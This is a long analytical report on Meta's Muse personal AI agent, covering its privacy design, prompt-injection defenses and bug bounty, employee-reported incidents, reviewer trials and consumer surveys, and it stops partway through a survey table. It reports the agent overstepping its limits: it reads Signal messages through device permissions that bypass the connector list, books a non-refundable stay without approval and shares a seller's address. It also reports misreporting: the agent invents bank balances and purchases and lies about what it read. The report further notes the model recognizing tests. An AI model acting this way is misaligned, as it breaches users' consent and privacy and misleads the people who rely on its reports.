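Meta says that Muse contains no ads and does not share people's conversations, or the data in their virtual machines, with Meta's ad systems. This promise applies to all users, whatever their settings.

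The promise covers only certain data. Many online shops report their sales to Meta to measure how well their ads work. If Muse buys a coat from one of these shops, Meta's ad systems could receive a record of the sale from the shop, as they could if the user had bought the coat without Muse. This would not break the promise, but a user who then saw an ad for matching gloves might reasonably think Meta had broken it.

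### The Confidential VM

In September, Meta said that the Muse Confidential VM, a version of Muse that would require less trust in the company, would arrive "later this year". It would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's conversations with Muse, with a key that only the user holds. Meta had apparently not released it by early December. Until it does, everyone who uses Muse is on the Secure VM, which Meta can open.

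Encryption protects stored data, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever runs the computer can then read it. The Confidential VM is meant to prevent this with a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that seals off part of the computer's memory. Programs inside the sealed part can work on the data without the machine's owner being able to read it. Users would manage their keys on their own devices.

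Meta is developing it with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal and later a private AI service called Confer. Users would still need a way to know that Meta's servers run the software it describes and not an altered copy with a back door. Meta plans to let selected security firms audit the source code regularly. It also plans to publish the finished program files and a public log that lets users check what they are connecting to. If this works, it would be hard to change the software secretly.

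The servers that run the language model need similar protection, because Muse now sends text out of the virtual machine for Muse Spark to process. Without it, Meta could read the text on its way to those servers or once it arrives, so the claim that "not even Meta can access" a user's conversations will depend on that protection.

Encryption would also not prevent prompt injection. Muse has to read the user's email to be useful, whoever holds the key. A malicious message would still reach it inside the Confidential VM, and the Sentinel would still have to stop whatever Muse tried to send in response. The Confidential VM would protect people from Meta, and from anyone who broke into Meta's servers or demanded data from the company.

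### Test results and the bug bounty

Meta's published safety tests of Muse Spark, the model that powers Muse, mostly address other dangers. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways people can't correct. It concludes that the remaining risks of using Muse Spark in Meta AI, the company's chatbot, are acceptable. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* finds that a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents at once stays within the same risk thresholds.

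These conclusions are weak evidence of how safe a mailbox is with Muse, because a model could refuse every request for help with a chemical weapon and still obey an instruction hidden in a newsletter. The first report also covers the model that Meta released in April, while Muse launched with version 1.3. It covers that model as part of a chatbot, without the accounts and tools that Muse has. Apollo Research found that the April model often recognized tests, which is another reason for caution. The most useful number for Muse would be the share of prompt injections that get past every layer of the finished product when skilled attackers have had time to adapt to its defenses.

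Meta ran its own tests of the agent. Sheasha wrote that the team had been using Muse since early 2026, and that handing over their own inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". The company also had people and AI agents act as attackers, and it invited security researchers to a private bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Such tests find problems that Meta can fix, but users can't tell from them how many remain.

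On launch day, Meta opened the bounty to everyone. It pays up to $300,000, with a limit of $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. According to Koebler, the $300,000 maximum is for an escape from the virtual machine that reaches Meta's services or internal networks, and is the highest payout on the company's bug bounty site.

The amounts are a rough guide to what Meta fears. Meta offers the most for an attack that reaches other users or Meta itself, but it offers more than 40% as much for tricking one person's agent, a large sum for a flaw that might expose a single mailbox. An attack that works on one Muse would probably work on many others, because they all run the same software. The offer gives researchers a reason to tell Meta about such an attack before anyone uses it. It is also consistent with Meta's admission that prompt injection remains unsolved, since the company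 would be unlikely to offer a reward for an attack it believed it had made impossible.

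## What Meta's employees reported before and after the launch

Meta built Muse's defenses mainly to stop attackers, but its employees have reported many problems that apparently involved no attacker. They test Muse in their daily lives, sometimes using versions the public doesn't have, and post the results on internal forums. Reuters saw one set of these posts around the launch on 8 September and reported on more than two dozen others in November.

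The posts are good evidence of what can go wrong with Muse, but not of how often it happens. Many of the November posts came from a group where employees report problems to the team building the agent, and people whose Muse had behaved well had little reason to write there.

### Before the launch

The September posts included some praise. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps* (Paul, 2026) quoted an employee who called Muse "the third participant" in a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia because it had been so useful for arranging itineraries and ground transportation.

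Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without mentioning them, and at times turned the monitoring off for no apparent reason. Travelers can check an itinerary before they leave, but people who think Muse is watching for tickets will stop checking themselves, and may not find out that it stopped until the tickets have sold out.

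Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had a simpler complaint. He had to keep logging back in, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

Other posts were about privacy. One employee reported that Muse had exposed someone's personal iCloud photos after being asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party.

Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about these incidents. Vishal Shah said at the launch that Muse had met the company's minimum requirements but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many failures Meta was willing to accept. Meta evidently accepted some, because employees were still reporting that week that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission.

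Two weeks later, employees raised a different privacy concern. Muse can make phone calls for its users. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) described internal posts showing that contractors had quietly placed some of the calls. *Meta Muse uses human staff for some functions* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing the news site 404 Media, said that Meta staff handled them. Someone who asks Muse to call a clinic might not expect a person working for Meta to learn the reason for the appointment.

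### Bank balances and a coffee table

One of the later posts came from an employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tide times. Paul (2026) reported in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* on 18 November that Muse had added two bank updates to its regular messages earlier that month, giving balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared that it was sending him someone else's information.

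Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't asked for and orders they hadn't placed. Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table for one employee, who called the exchange "not my conversation" (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). The offer raised concern about a "possible cross-account context leak", in which text from one person's conversation reaches another person's agent (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, Fortune).

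Many of the odd messages read like replies to questions the recipients had never asked, according to a passage from the Reuters story that Waldvogel (2026) quoted on Mastodon. Either a reply delivered to the wrong person or one made up by a language model would look like this.

### Leaked or made up

One user's data could leak to another even if both virtual machines were working properly. The servers that run Muse Spark presumably handle requests from many users, and if the software mixed up two requests, one user could receive another's answer.

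Antipov (2026) reports in *Самый защищённый мессенджер не спас от ИИ*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab, that in early November Meta disclosed flaws that could have exposed the chats of employees who were testing Muse, as well as their tokens, which a program uses to prove that it is logged in. A flaw that an attacker could exploit is different from a fault that sends messages to the wrong people by itself, and nothing published connects the two.

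In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave the feedback group another explanation. Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions, and it appeared to be hallucinating messages in response. He wrote that these hallucinations "unfortunately bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances, security and safety. He said Muse had also given people updates on Bitcoin balances.

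This mechanism is plausible. The agent's software can send the model an instruction that the user never sees, such as one to follow up with something helpful. If nothing has happened since the last conversation, the model has nothing true to report and may write the sort of message a personal assistant might send, and bank balances are an obvious subject. The exact cents are only weak evidence against this, because a language model can write $2,722.58 as easily as $2,700.

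The subjects of the messages don't show whether they were leaked or made up. People might really discuss childcare, careers and secondhand furniture with Muse, but a model could easily invent messages about them too. The apparent bias toward money and security may also partly reflect what employees chose to report, since someone who received an invented message about the weather might not have noticed anything wrong.

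Reuters could not establish whether Muse was showing people real data or making it up. Three days later, Ma wrote in Fortune that the random messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but the sentence doesn't name anyone who confirmed this or give any evidence. The confirmation probably came from Meta, because the sentence follows the team member's explanation and comes just before a statement from a Meta spokesperson.

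It also goes further than what Meta told Reuters. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, said that *many* of the messages flagged as possible mix-ups were hallucinations, which leaves open what the rest were. Fortune based its account of the posts on Reuters' reporting, so its article is not independent evidence for the stronger claim.

Hallucination is the more likely explanation for most of the messages. The team member described a specific cause, and no published account identifies a real person whose balance or coffee table appeared in someone else's chat. But the team member said only that Muse appeared to be hallucinating. Meta's records should show which session produced the fishing message and what text the model received before writing it. If Meta described that evidence or let an outside auditor examine it, people would not have to take the company's word.

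Invented messages can also do harm. Someone who believes a false balance might spend money they don't have, or be on the phone all afternoon with a bank about an account that doesn't exist. Meta's designers said they had set a high standard for unrequested messages, and a tide report with two made-up bank balances falls well below it. The Sentinel doesn't check what Muse tells its own user, so it does little to prevent such messages.

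Employees also complained that Muse made up purchases and got prices wrong, according to Antipov. A wrong price in the chat does less damage if the user sees the correct total before paying. An invented purchase could cause more trouble, since someone who thinks Muse has already ordered a birthday present won't order one.

### How Muse read Signal messages

Reuters reported that an employee using Muse on her personal phone received a reminder to answer her sister's Signal message. The employee wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps" and called the incident an extreme privacy violation.

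Signal is a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender's and the recipient's devices can decrypt a message. After the recipient's phone decrypts it, though, the phone may show the text in a notification. Any program that can read the notification can read the message without breaking the encryption.

A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones. He had discovered this after Muse sent him unsolicited messages about apps he had never connected.

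Reuters described the employee's post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to repeat what she had seen. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different systems:

| Device | Result | Permission that Muse used |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse retrieved the message text | Access to push notifications |
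| Apple laptop (macOS) | Muse retrieved the message text | Accessibility and screenshot tools |
| iPhone | The requests failed | None |

The accessibility tools on a Mac help people with disabilities use their computers, for example by letting one program read another program's window and press its buttons. An agent can use the same functions to work in any app. The iPhone result is less surprising, since Apple doesn't normally let one iPhone app read another's notifications.

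In both successful tests, Muse bypassed the connectors and used permissions it had received during setup. Agents are useful partly because they often look for another way to do a task when the obvious one is blocked. If a shop has no connector, for example, people want Muse to try the shop's website. But in these tests, Muse got around the list where users are supposed to choose what it can see.

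The testers told Muse to read the messages, while the employee received her reminder without asking for anything. The tests therefore show that Muse could access Signal messages on these devices, but not how often it did so unprompted. The evidence of unprompted access comes from her post and her colleague's.

The connectors and the device permissions are separate systems. Muse's settings show which services a user has connected, and the Sentinel enforces those choices. Android or macOS controls access to notifications and the screen. Someone could see that Signal isn't on the list of connected services and reasonably conclude that Muse couldn't read their Signal messages.

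Notification access also covers far more than one app. In a week, a phone may display login codes, medical appointments, bank alerts and messages from dozens of people who never agreed to let Meta's agent read them. If Muse repeats a friend's message in a chat, Meta may use it for training as part of that conversation unless the user has opted out.

Notifications could also be a route for prompt injection. If Muse reads every notification, anyone who can text its user can attempt an injection. The connectors at least let users choose which inboxes to expose to this risk.

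### A booking and a visitor

Muse is supposed to ask before it spends money. Yet one employee reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

It is unclear how this happened. The approval steps in Link make such a mistake unlikely, but Link is not the only way to pay. If the employee was logged in to Airbnb with a saved card, Muse might have finished the booking on the website without using Link. The code that Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected on launch day had an "Allow or Deny" step before every form of payment, so in that case either the step failed or Muse did not treat the final click as a purchase. The employee may also have agreed to something earlier that Muse treated as approval, or may have been using a test version with different rules.

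A customer in the same position would have a weak claim to the money. Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms of service hold them responsible for what the agent does.

An incident outside the company shows how an agent can surprise its user without breaking an approval rule. In late September, Matt Robb posted screenshots of what Muse had done with his Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse had negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb hadn't realized anyone was coming, according to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026). The price was a lowball offer, according to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). Meta said it was investigating and that Muse usually asks for permission.

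The likely answer came in October. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* drew on a report by *The Guardian*, which had reviewed messages from the exchange. A standing setting allowed Muse to answer Marketplace messages, but Robb had expected it to ask him again before arranging a visit. Muse's reply suggested that he was home, but he was out when the buyer came for the keyboard he was selling. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without it.

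Robb's case suggests that users can approve a whole negotiation in advance, which Meta's launch announcement had left unclear. That is convenient for questions about a keyboard's condition, but the same permission apparently covered the price and Robb's home address. Sharing an address has much more serious consequences than describing the keyboard, so it would make sense for Muse to ask again first.

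### Meta's replies

Meta responded to Reuters and Fortune in November. Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said the company puts safety first, tests extensively and keeps updating its products to improve protections. He said Meta had already addressed many of the apparent account mix-ups, which he attributed to hallucination. He said Muse has to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

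The spokesperson quoted by Ma added that employee testing is a core part of product development and exists to produce this kind of feedback. Employees have different versions of Muse from the public's, with some extra functions. On Android, users have to opt in before any app, including Muse, can read their notifications. On a Mac, they have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

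The difference between versions is a fair point about most of the posts, since companies give unfinished software to their staff to find failures before customers do. But it doesn't explain the Signal result, because the staff of Signal and the AI Now Institute don't work for Meta and presumably used the public version. Two successful tests on different systems are also hard to dismiss as an isolated incident.

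Meta has the data to support its claim that the incidents were isolated, including how many unprompted messages Muse sends in a week and what share of them users report as false or as someone else's. Roberts gave no such figures in his statement. Outsiders will also find it hard to assess the fix, since the post about the bank balances was less than three weeks old when he said Meta had addressed many of the messages.

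Meta's answer about permissions seems to contradict the employee who said that notification access was on by default, but Meta and the employee may be describing the same process. Muse's setup might ask every Android user to turn on notification access, so that people technically opt in but most simply accept the app's suggestion. Alternatively, the employees' version might have had different settings.

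Even a user who turned the permission on may not have understood it. Android has one permission that lets an app show notifications and another that lets it read other apps' notifications, and people could easily mistake the second for the first. A Mac owner who clicks twice to let Muse control the screen has given it broad access, but may be thinking of the form they want it to fill in and not of their private messages. In another passage quoted by Waldvogel, Reuters concluded that Meta was interpreting users' permissions broadly, and noted that this approach had long brought the company criticism and large fines.

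Mark Zuckerberg cited Muse's separate virtual machines and users' control over connected apps when he dismissed calls for industry-wide AI safety standards, according to Paul. Zuckerberg argued that companies already have reasons to build safe products because they need their customers' trust and want to avoid legal risks. The Signal tests revealed a way around one of the controls he cited, which complicates his argument.

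### What failed in each case

The reports point to different parts of Muse, so a single fix would not have prevented them all.

| Reported incident | What failed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balances, childcare request, coffee table | Probably truthfulness, possibly isolation between accounts | Several employees' posts, with the cause disputed |
| Invented purchases and wrong prices | Truthfulness | Employees' posts |
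| Signal reminder | Permissions | An employee's post, and tests that repeated the access on two systems |
| iCloud photos | Permissions | An employee's post |
| Airbnb booking | Approval | An employee's post |
| Marketplace pickup | Approval, which was too broad | The seller's screenshots, and messages reviewed by *The Guardian* |
| Ticket monitoring and logouts | Ordinary reliability | Two employees' posts |

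A failure of isolation would be the most serious of these because users can't prevent it. They can't see the servers where a mix-up would happen, and careful settings on their own accounts wouldn't help if another person's agent received their data. It is also the least certain item in the table. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) rightly warns against treating the unexplained balances and the Signal tests as one confirmed breach.

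The permission problem is the best established. Users can limit it by denying Muse access to notifications and the screen, but Muse then can't do the tasks that need that access. The approval failures are harder to prevent through settings. Robb could have turned off the standing permission for Marketplace replies, but an employee whose agent acts without asking for approval has no setting to change.

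### What Apple and Signal changed

Apple updated macOS the same week Reuters published its findings, after a columnist for *Inc.* magazine accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. The update limited the use of the accessibility tools and added permissions for AI agents, according to Antipov. The Mac test describes how Muse behaved before the update and may no longer work the same way.

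Apple has to be careful with such limits because some people can't use a computer without the accessibility tools. Bot Mutiny also reports that Apple was testing more specific permissions for powerful Mac apps but was not revoking access that users had already approved, so people who gave Muse broad access in September may have to remove it themselves.

Signal responded on 20 November by blocking screenshots of its chats by default, though it acknowledges that the protection is incomplete and varies between systems. Blocking screenshots would address part of the method Muse used on the Mac, but not necessarily the one it used on Android, which relied on notifications. Android users can set Signal to leave message text out of its notifications, or withdraw Muse's permission to read notifications.

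Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, had worried about AI agents long before Muse existed. A year earlier, Nolan (2025) reported in *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat* her warning that agents endangered secure messaging apps and that consumers and businesses were unprepared for the risks. After the Reuters tests, Whittaker criticized Meta's approach to privacy and proposed giving apps a technical way to block AI agents' access.

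Her proposal would move part of the decision from the user to the maker of each app. This has an advantage for a messaging service, because a chat belongs to at least two people and only one of them chose to install Muse. But a shop could use the same switch to block an agent its customers want to use, perhaps because the agent compares its prices with a competitor's.

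## What reviewers found when they used Muse

Reviewers who used the released version of Muse for their own errands disagreed about it as much as Meta's employees, who sometimes tested unfinished versions. Eli Tan of the New York Times called it "the most useful AI app I have ever used", as quoted in The Week's *Muse* (2026). Wright (2026) gave it three jobs for the Gizmodo article *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel* and had to finish all three by hand.

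The most detailed trials appeared between 9 September, the day after the launch, and 12 October. Muse and some of the websites it uses have changed since then.

### Email and calendar

Email drew the fewest complaints. An investor who writes a newsletter connected four Gmail accounts on the first day, according to MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse*. The investor needed the date of a 2023 move from Ithaca to Sacramento for taxes, but couldn't remember which account held the plane ticket. Muse could search all four at once, while the investor had been able to connect only one to Claude or ChatGPT. This was the best use for Muse the investor had found so far.

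Muse also found messages that people had overlooked. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) describes having Muse search a crowded Gmail inbox for companies offering products to review. It found an important offer that Radochia had missed, then kept track of the replies. Lance Ulanoff reports a similar experience in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*. Muse found an important message in Ulanoff's inbox and drafted a reply, which Ulanoff helped edit before Muse sent it.

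These trials provide little evidence of how many messages Muse misses. Successes like these are easy to notice because Muse shows the user what it has found, but nobody notices a message that both the user and Muse overlook.

Wright's experience was more mixed. After several late flights, Wright had to pay for rides home in the early hours, and Muse drafted refund requests to the airlines from screenshots of the receipts. Wright found the drafts "courteous, but firm". However, the airlines didn't accept them by email, and Muse mentioned this only in one of the drafts. Wright had to enter the information on the airlines' websites, though Muse's text was still useful there.

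Muse easily added a dinner reservation to Wright's calendar. Lenny's Newsletter also tested calendar management and had Muse produce a morning newsletter for the family, according to ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026). The review's headline praised Muse for getting the consumer experience right.

These tasks suit an agent built on a language model because they mostly involve finding and writing text, the connectors give Muse direct access to the data, and the user can correct a bad draft before sending it.

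### Research, games and role-play

Research went less smoothly. When the investor asked Muse for the main points of a couple of podcasts, it summarized media coverage of the episodes instead of the conversations. The investor noticed, told it to go through the actual podcast, and asked for the ten most interesting quotes, which were ready the next morning.

Someone who hadn't noticed could have repeated a journalist's opinion as something the guest said. The quotes could also have been hallucinated, but the investor didn't report checking them against the recording.

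Mike Pearl, writing for Gizmodo, tried more playful requests. According to Gear Live (2026), Muse built a 3D adventure game, an imitation of the Mac operating system and 50 versions of a theme song in different genres. The imitation Mac had a working "About This Computer" window, but Pearl called the adventure "a very bad game" even after repeated attempts. The dubstep and sea shanty versions of the song sounded much alike.

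In *'No One Is Like This'*, Cole (2026) reported for 404 Media that a user named Vanniall deliberately tested whether Muse would stop a role-play about a fan that pushed at sexual boundaries. Muse encouraged the role-play and sent sexual messages while playing real people. Muse is open only to adults, but the people it imitated had no say in being imitated.

### Restaurants, rooms and flights

Wright asked Muse to find a reasonably priced table for two in Midtown Manhattan at 6 pm, before a play. Muse suggested a Mediterranean restaurant and promptly made the reservation when Wright agreed. Wright enjoyed seeing the confirmation arrive, but then read the menu and found that the prices were well above the requested range. After more discussion and some slow replies, Wright decided to walk in to a favorite restaurant instead.

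Muse followed the approval rule here, since Wright told it to book. But Wright approved the restaurant assuming Muse had checked the prices, and the rule is less useful when users approve something based on wrong information.

The investor asked for an Airbnb near Mendocino, California, for eight adults from 26 to 31 December. Muse opened Airbnb in its browser, filled in the search form and returned a long text listing several places. The investor doubted that many people would accept the first suggestion without looking at it. Those who opened every listing to compare them would save little time compared with searching Airbnb themselves.

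As a test, the investor told Muse to book the first option. Muse reached the payment step and asked for approval, which the investor refused. Muse then explained that it couldn't have completed the booking anyway, because Airbnb requires an account and it didn't have the login. This explanation would have been more useful before the request for approval.

Wright mainly used Muse to look for flights. Wright estimated that comparing round trips on Expedia and getting to the checkout would have taken about twenty minutes. Doing this with Muse took a long, disorganized conversation, and Wright kept scrolling up to remember the earlier options. Muse couldn't connect directly to Expedia. United bans bots from its website, and when Wright took over Muse's browser to log in by hand, the site rejected the login.

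Both reviewers had trouble comparing options in a chat. Muse gave the investor what the review called a wall of text, although Meta's designers had recognized that a long message is a poor way to present an itinerary.

Bookings also give Muse more chances to fail than inbox searches do, because it has to understand the request, find something suitable, read the price correctly, log in and complete several pages of forms. As a hypothetical example, if a booking took ten independent steps and Muse had a 95% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole booking only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

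### Groceries, a jacket and deodorant

When Tan had Muse order groceries, it checked with Tan before buying anything. It also asked the investor before each payment. The approval step worked in these trials, but not in the Airbnb booking that a Meta employee reported.

The investor's purchases failed for other reasons. Muse spent a couple of minutes looking for winter jackets and recommended one from Patagonia. When the investor decided to buy it, Muse said the discount it had shown was no longer available. It explained that it had used a catalog search and a wider web search.

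The investor guessed that the old price came from the product lists that shops upload to Meta for advertising, often only once a day. Juozas Kaziukėnas had found that Muse's code includes a search of Shopify's catalog, which is another possible source, since any stored list can contain an outdated price. Muse corrected the price before the investor paid.

Next, the investor shared an Amazon login and asked for men's deodorant. Muse found the product and got as far as payment, but the order would not have arrived until 15 September, almost a week later. Amazon's own app offered the same product with delivery in two days, so the investor stopped Muse and ordered it there. Amazon banned Muse later in September.

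The investor tried to order a Chipotle bowl from DoorDash through Muse but couldn't get past the login. When the investor told Muse to log in through Google, Google asked whether the attempt was genuine. The investor confirmed that it was, but the login started over, and after three rounds the investor gave up.

1Password's support for Muse, which arrived on 22 October, might have helped with some of these login problems, but it would not have fixed the old price or the slow delivery. Radochia was still unsure about letting an AI make purchases and avoided the issue by not allowing Muse to buy anything.

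### Jobs that run in the background

Radochia's favorite task was having Muse search eBay twice a day for old electronics such as Palm organizers and Apple PowerBooks. The first results were poor, with items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. Radochia then asked for newly listed items that were new in the box or in excellent condition and had a fixed "Buy It Now" price. After that, the search "worked perfectly" and saved Radochia about 30 minutes of looking every evening.

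Muse also searched the web every couple of hours for news on Radochia's interests. Radochia needed only a few messages to get a good mix of articles. Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts* also praised automated jobs like this.

These results are much better than those of the Meta employee whose ticket monitoring stopped after about 15 minutes. The difference may be that Muse runs a new, short eBay search twice a day, while it has to keep refreshing a page to catch tickets that sell out in minutes. Radochia would also probably never learn of a PowerBook that Muse had overlooked, whereas a missed ticket is obvious.

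Muse called Tan's dental insurer, gave the member ID, answered a security question and stayed on hold until it could transfer Tan to a representative. This is a good use for an assistant, but Reuters reported in September that human contractors had placed some of Muse's calls. A person may have made Tan's call, so its success is weaker evidence about the software.

### Speed and the weekly allowance

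The investor was impressed by Muse's speed, especially compared with Instinct, a startup's agent still in private testing. Instinct took an hour to answer the same Airbnb request and eight minutes to respond about DoorDash. But Wright complained that Muse was slow.

The two reviewers may have judged Muse by different standards, since the investor compared it with another agent and Wright compared it with doing the job in person. Muse may also have slowed down in the five weeks between the reviews as more people started using it, but neither reviewer measured this.

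How much people can do for free also depends on the task. Meta measures usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The free plan allowed 100 million tokens a week at launch. The $20 plan allows 500 million and the $100 plan allows 3 billion.

The investor used 81% of the free allowance in about a day. At that rate, the $20 plan would last only six days. Radochia's regular searches used about 6% a day, or 42% a week, and Pearl's game, imitation Mac and songs used 11% in total. The investor's total was probably so high because Muse had to process the text of many web pages and of email from four accounts.

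Wang's claim that the free plan is enough for the vast majority of users fits Radochia's experience, but someone who regularly uses Muse on shopping and travel sites might need to pay.

### What Muse records about people

The Verge's reviewer turned Muse into a purple cat and tried it on everyday tasks. AInauten's summary of the review, *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*, reports that shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, but that Muse gathered far more personal information on its own than the reviewer had expected.

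Reece Rogers had the same reservation in a Wired review quoted by The Week. Rogers found Muse's ability to browse the web "genuinely impressive" but began to wonder whether it was "more obsessed with collecting data about me" than with helping. Every conversation started to feel to Rogers like a way to get more data for Meta.

Muse's internal instructions give some support to these suspicions. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reviewed instructions for Muse to map its users and their contacts, including people who have never used it. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), drawing on a report by Wired, described a page about each person, updated hourly, that covers their history, their relationships and ways for the user to strengthen the connection.

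A page about a friend could help with the dinner party in Meta's announcement, since Muse has to remember who is a vegetarian. Users can open and edit Muse's memory files, but their friends may not know that these pages exist and have no comparable control over what Muse records about them.

Time also found that Muse shares anonymized insights across its system. In an interview at the launch, quoted by MBI Deep Dives, the journalist Alex Heath had told Zuckerberg that agents would learn "anonymized insights from the rest of the fleet". Zuckerberg didn't dispute this, but talked instead about agents that would interact with each other. He said that most of that interaction was not in the first release.

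The model may not follow Meta's instructions for Muse every hour or for every contact, so The Verge's trial is useful as a record of what a user actually saw.

In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026) counted the same access to data among Muse's main strengths. Muse can draw on a user's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts, and iPhone owners can easily add contacts, reminders and health data. Siegler also praised the Ideas tab and liked Muse more than almost anything Meta had made in years. He wrote more about Muse's design than about specific errands.

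A more serious complaint is that Muse looked at data without permission. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reported that Muse browsed a writer's texts and then lied about what it was doing. The *Inc.* columnist had a similar complaint about Messages on the Mac. A language model can give a false account of its actions without intending to deceive, but users still need a true answer when they ask Muse what it has read.

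### Why the verdicts differ

| Review | Published in 2026 | Access mentioned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, quoted by The Week | By 5 October | Bank accounts, Gmail, Google Docs and Sheets, Ticketmaster, OpenTable | The most useful AI app Tan had used |
| MBI Deep Dives | 9 September | Four Gmail accounts, an Amazon login | Fast and promising, but worse than existing apps for booking and shopping |
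| Ulanoff in TechRadar | 28 September | Email | Personal agents will probably change the world |
| Radochia | 6 October | Gmail | A good first agent, with enough value to justify $20 a month |
| Wright | 12 October | Gmail, Google Calendar | Clunky and "not encouraging" |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks reviewers chose. Radochia and Wright published within a week of each other, and both connected Gmail. But Radochia mostly asked Muse to search, filter and report back, while Wright asked it to complete transactions on other companies' websites. The investor tried both kinds of task and was happy with the email search, but was unwilling to give up the apps for Airbnb, DoorDash and Amazon.

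The effect of giving Muse more access is less clear. Tan connected the most services and was the most enthusiastic, and connecting an account avoids the login problems that stopped the investor and Wright. But Tan may have connected so many services because the first few worked well. Wide access doesn't guarantee success either. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) describes a writer who gave Muse access to email, credit cards and health data and had it help with the children's schedules.

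Some of the harshest articles stem from their writers' opinions of Meta. In *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, Bode (2026) objects to handing everyday tasks to what he calls a "violently-unethical online ad monopoly". In *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, Grush (2026) likes the idea of an AI that works quietly in the background but refuses to use this one, largely for lack of trust. Android Authority published Grush's refusal four days before it published Radochia's praise.

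*Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory* (Moore, 2026), TechRadar's most hostile article on Muse, is labeled as opinion. According to its headline and subtitle, Muse was designed by people who don't do real work and takes "the life out of your life". This is an objection to Muse's purpose, not to how well it performs tasks, so the article shouldn't count as a failed trial.

The reviewers are also unusual users. Few people have four Gmail accounts to search or an inbox full of offers from publicists. Technology writers are probably better than most people at rewording a request that fails, as Radochia did with eBay. However, *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports very little learning curve after a few days of testing for Engadget. This supports Meta's claim that Muse is simple to use, though starting to use an agent may be easier than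 getting a good result from it.

Individual trials can reveal a problem, such as the DoorDash login loop, but they can't show how common it is. Suppose Muse completed a certain kind of booking 80% of the time. If three reviewers each tried it once, there would be a 51% chance that all three bookings succeeded (0.8³) and a 49% chance that at least one failed. Readers could therefore get quite different impressions of Muse by luck alone.

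A systematic test would give Muse the same errands many times, from different accounts, and record how often it finished them correctly, how long each errand took, and how often a person had to step in. Repeating the test every month would show whether Muse was improving. That is hard to judge from the investor's trial in September and Wright's in October because they tried different things.

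## Whether consumers will let Muse spend their money

Radochia thought Muse was worth $20 a month but didn't let it buy anything, and many Americans seem equally cautious about AI agents. SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, surveyed 2,026 US adults online and published the results in early November. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that 68% of respondents used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. Yet 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had asked for.

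The 68% is probably too high for agents in the strict sense, since many people would count a chatbot as one. Discomfort ranged from a low of 34% among Millennials to a high of 65% among Boomers. Gen Z, at 47%, was warier than Millennials, so older people's dislike of new technology doesn't fully explain the differences.

### Searching, choosing and paying

People are already willing to start shopping in a chat. Traffic from AI assistants and chatbots to retail websites rose 693% during the 2025 holiday season, according to a Reuters figure cited by Sataua (2026) in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*. That growth was probably from a small base, and these shoppers still chose and paid for the goods themselves.

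Surveys about going further have used quite different questions. Sataua also cited one by *Vogue Business*. *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes a report by Okta, which sells login software. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) covers one by the consulting firm Accenture. Deloitte, another consulting firm, surveyed banking customers.

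| Survey | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Vogue* Business | Outsourcing shopping to an agent, even one that knew their taste and past purchases | 31% would do it |
| Okta, North America | Letting AI make final decisions and act for them, or handle routine matters | 37% were ready |
| Okta, North America | Letting AI act when they could approve or undo the action | More than 50% were willing, for most uses |
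| Deloitte | An agent acting on their finances without approval | 83% would feel anxious |
| Accenture | An agent completing transactions without approval | 10% already trusted agents to do this |

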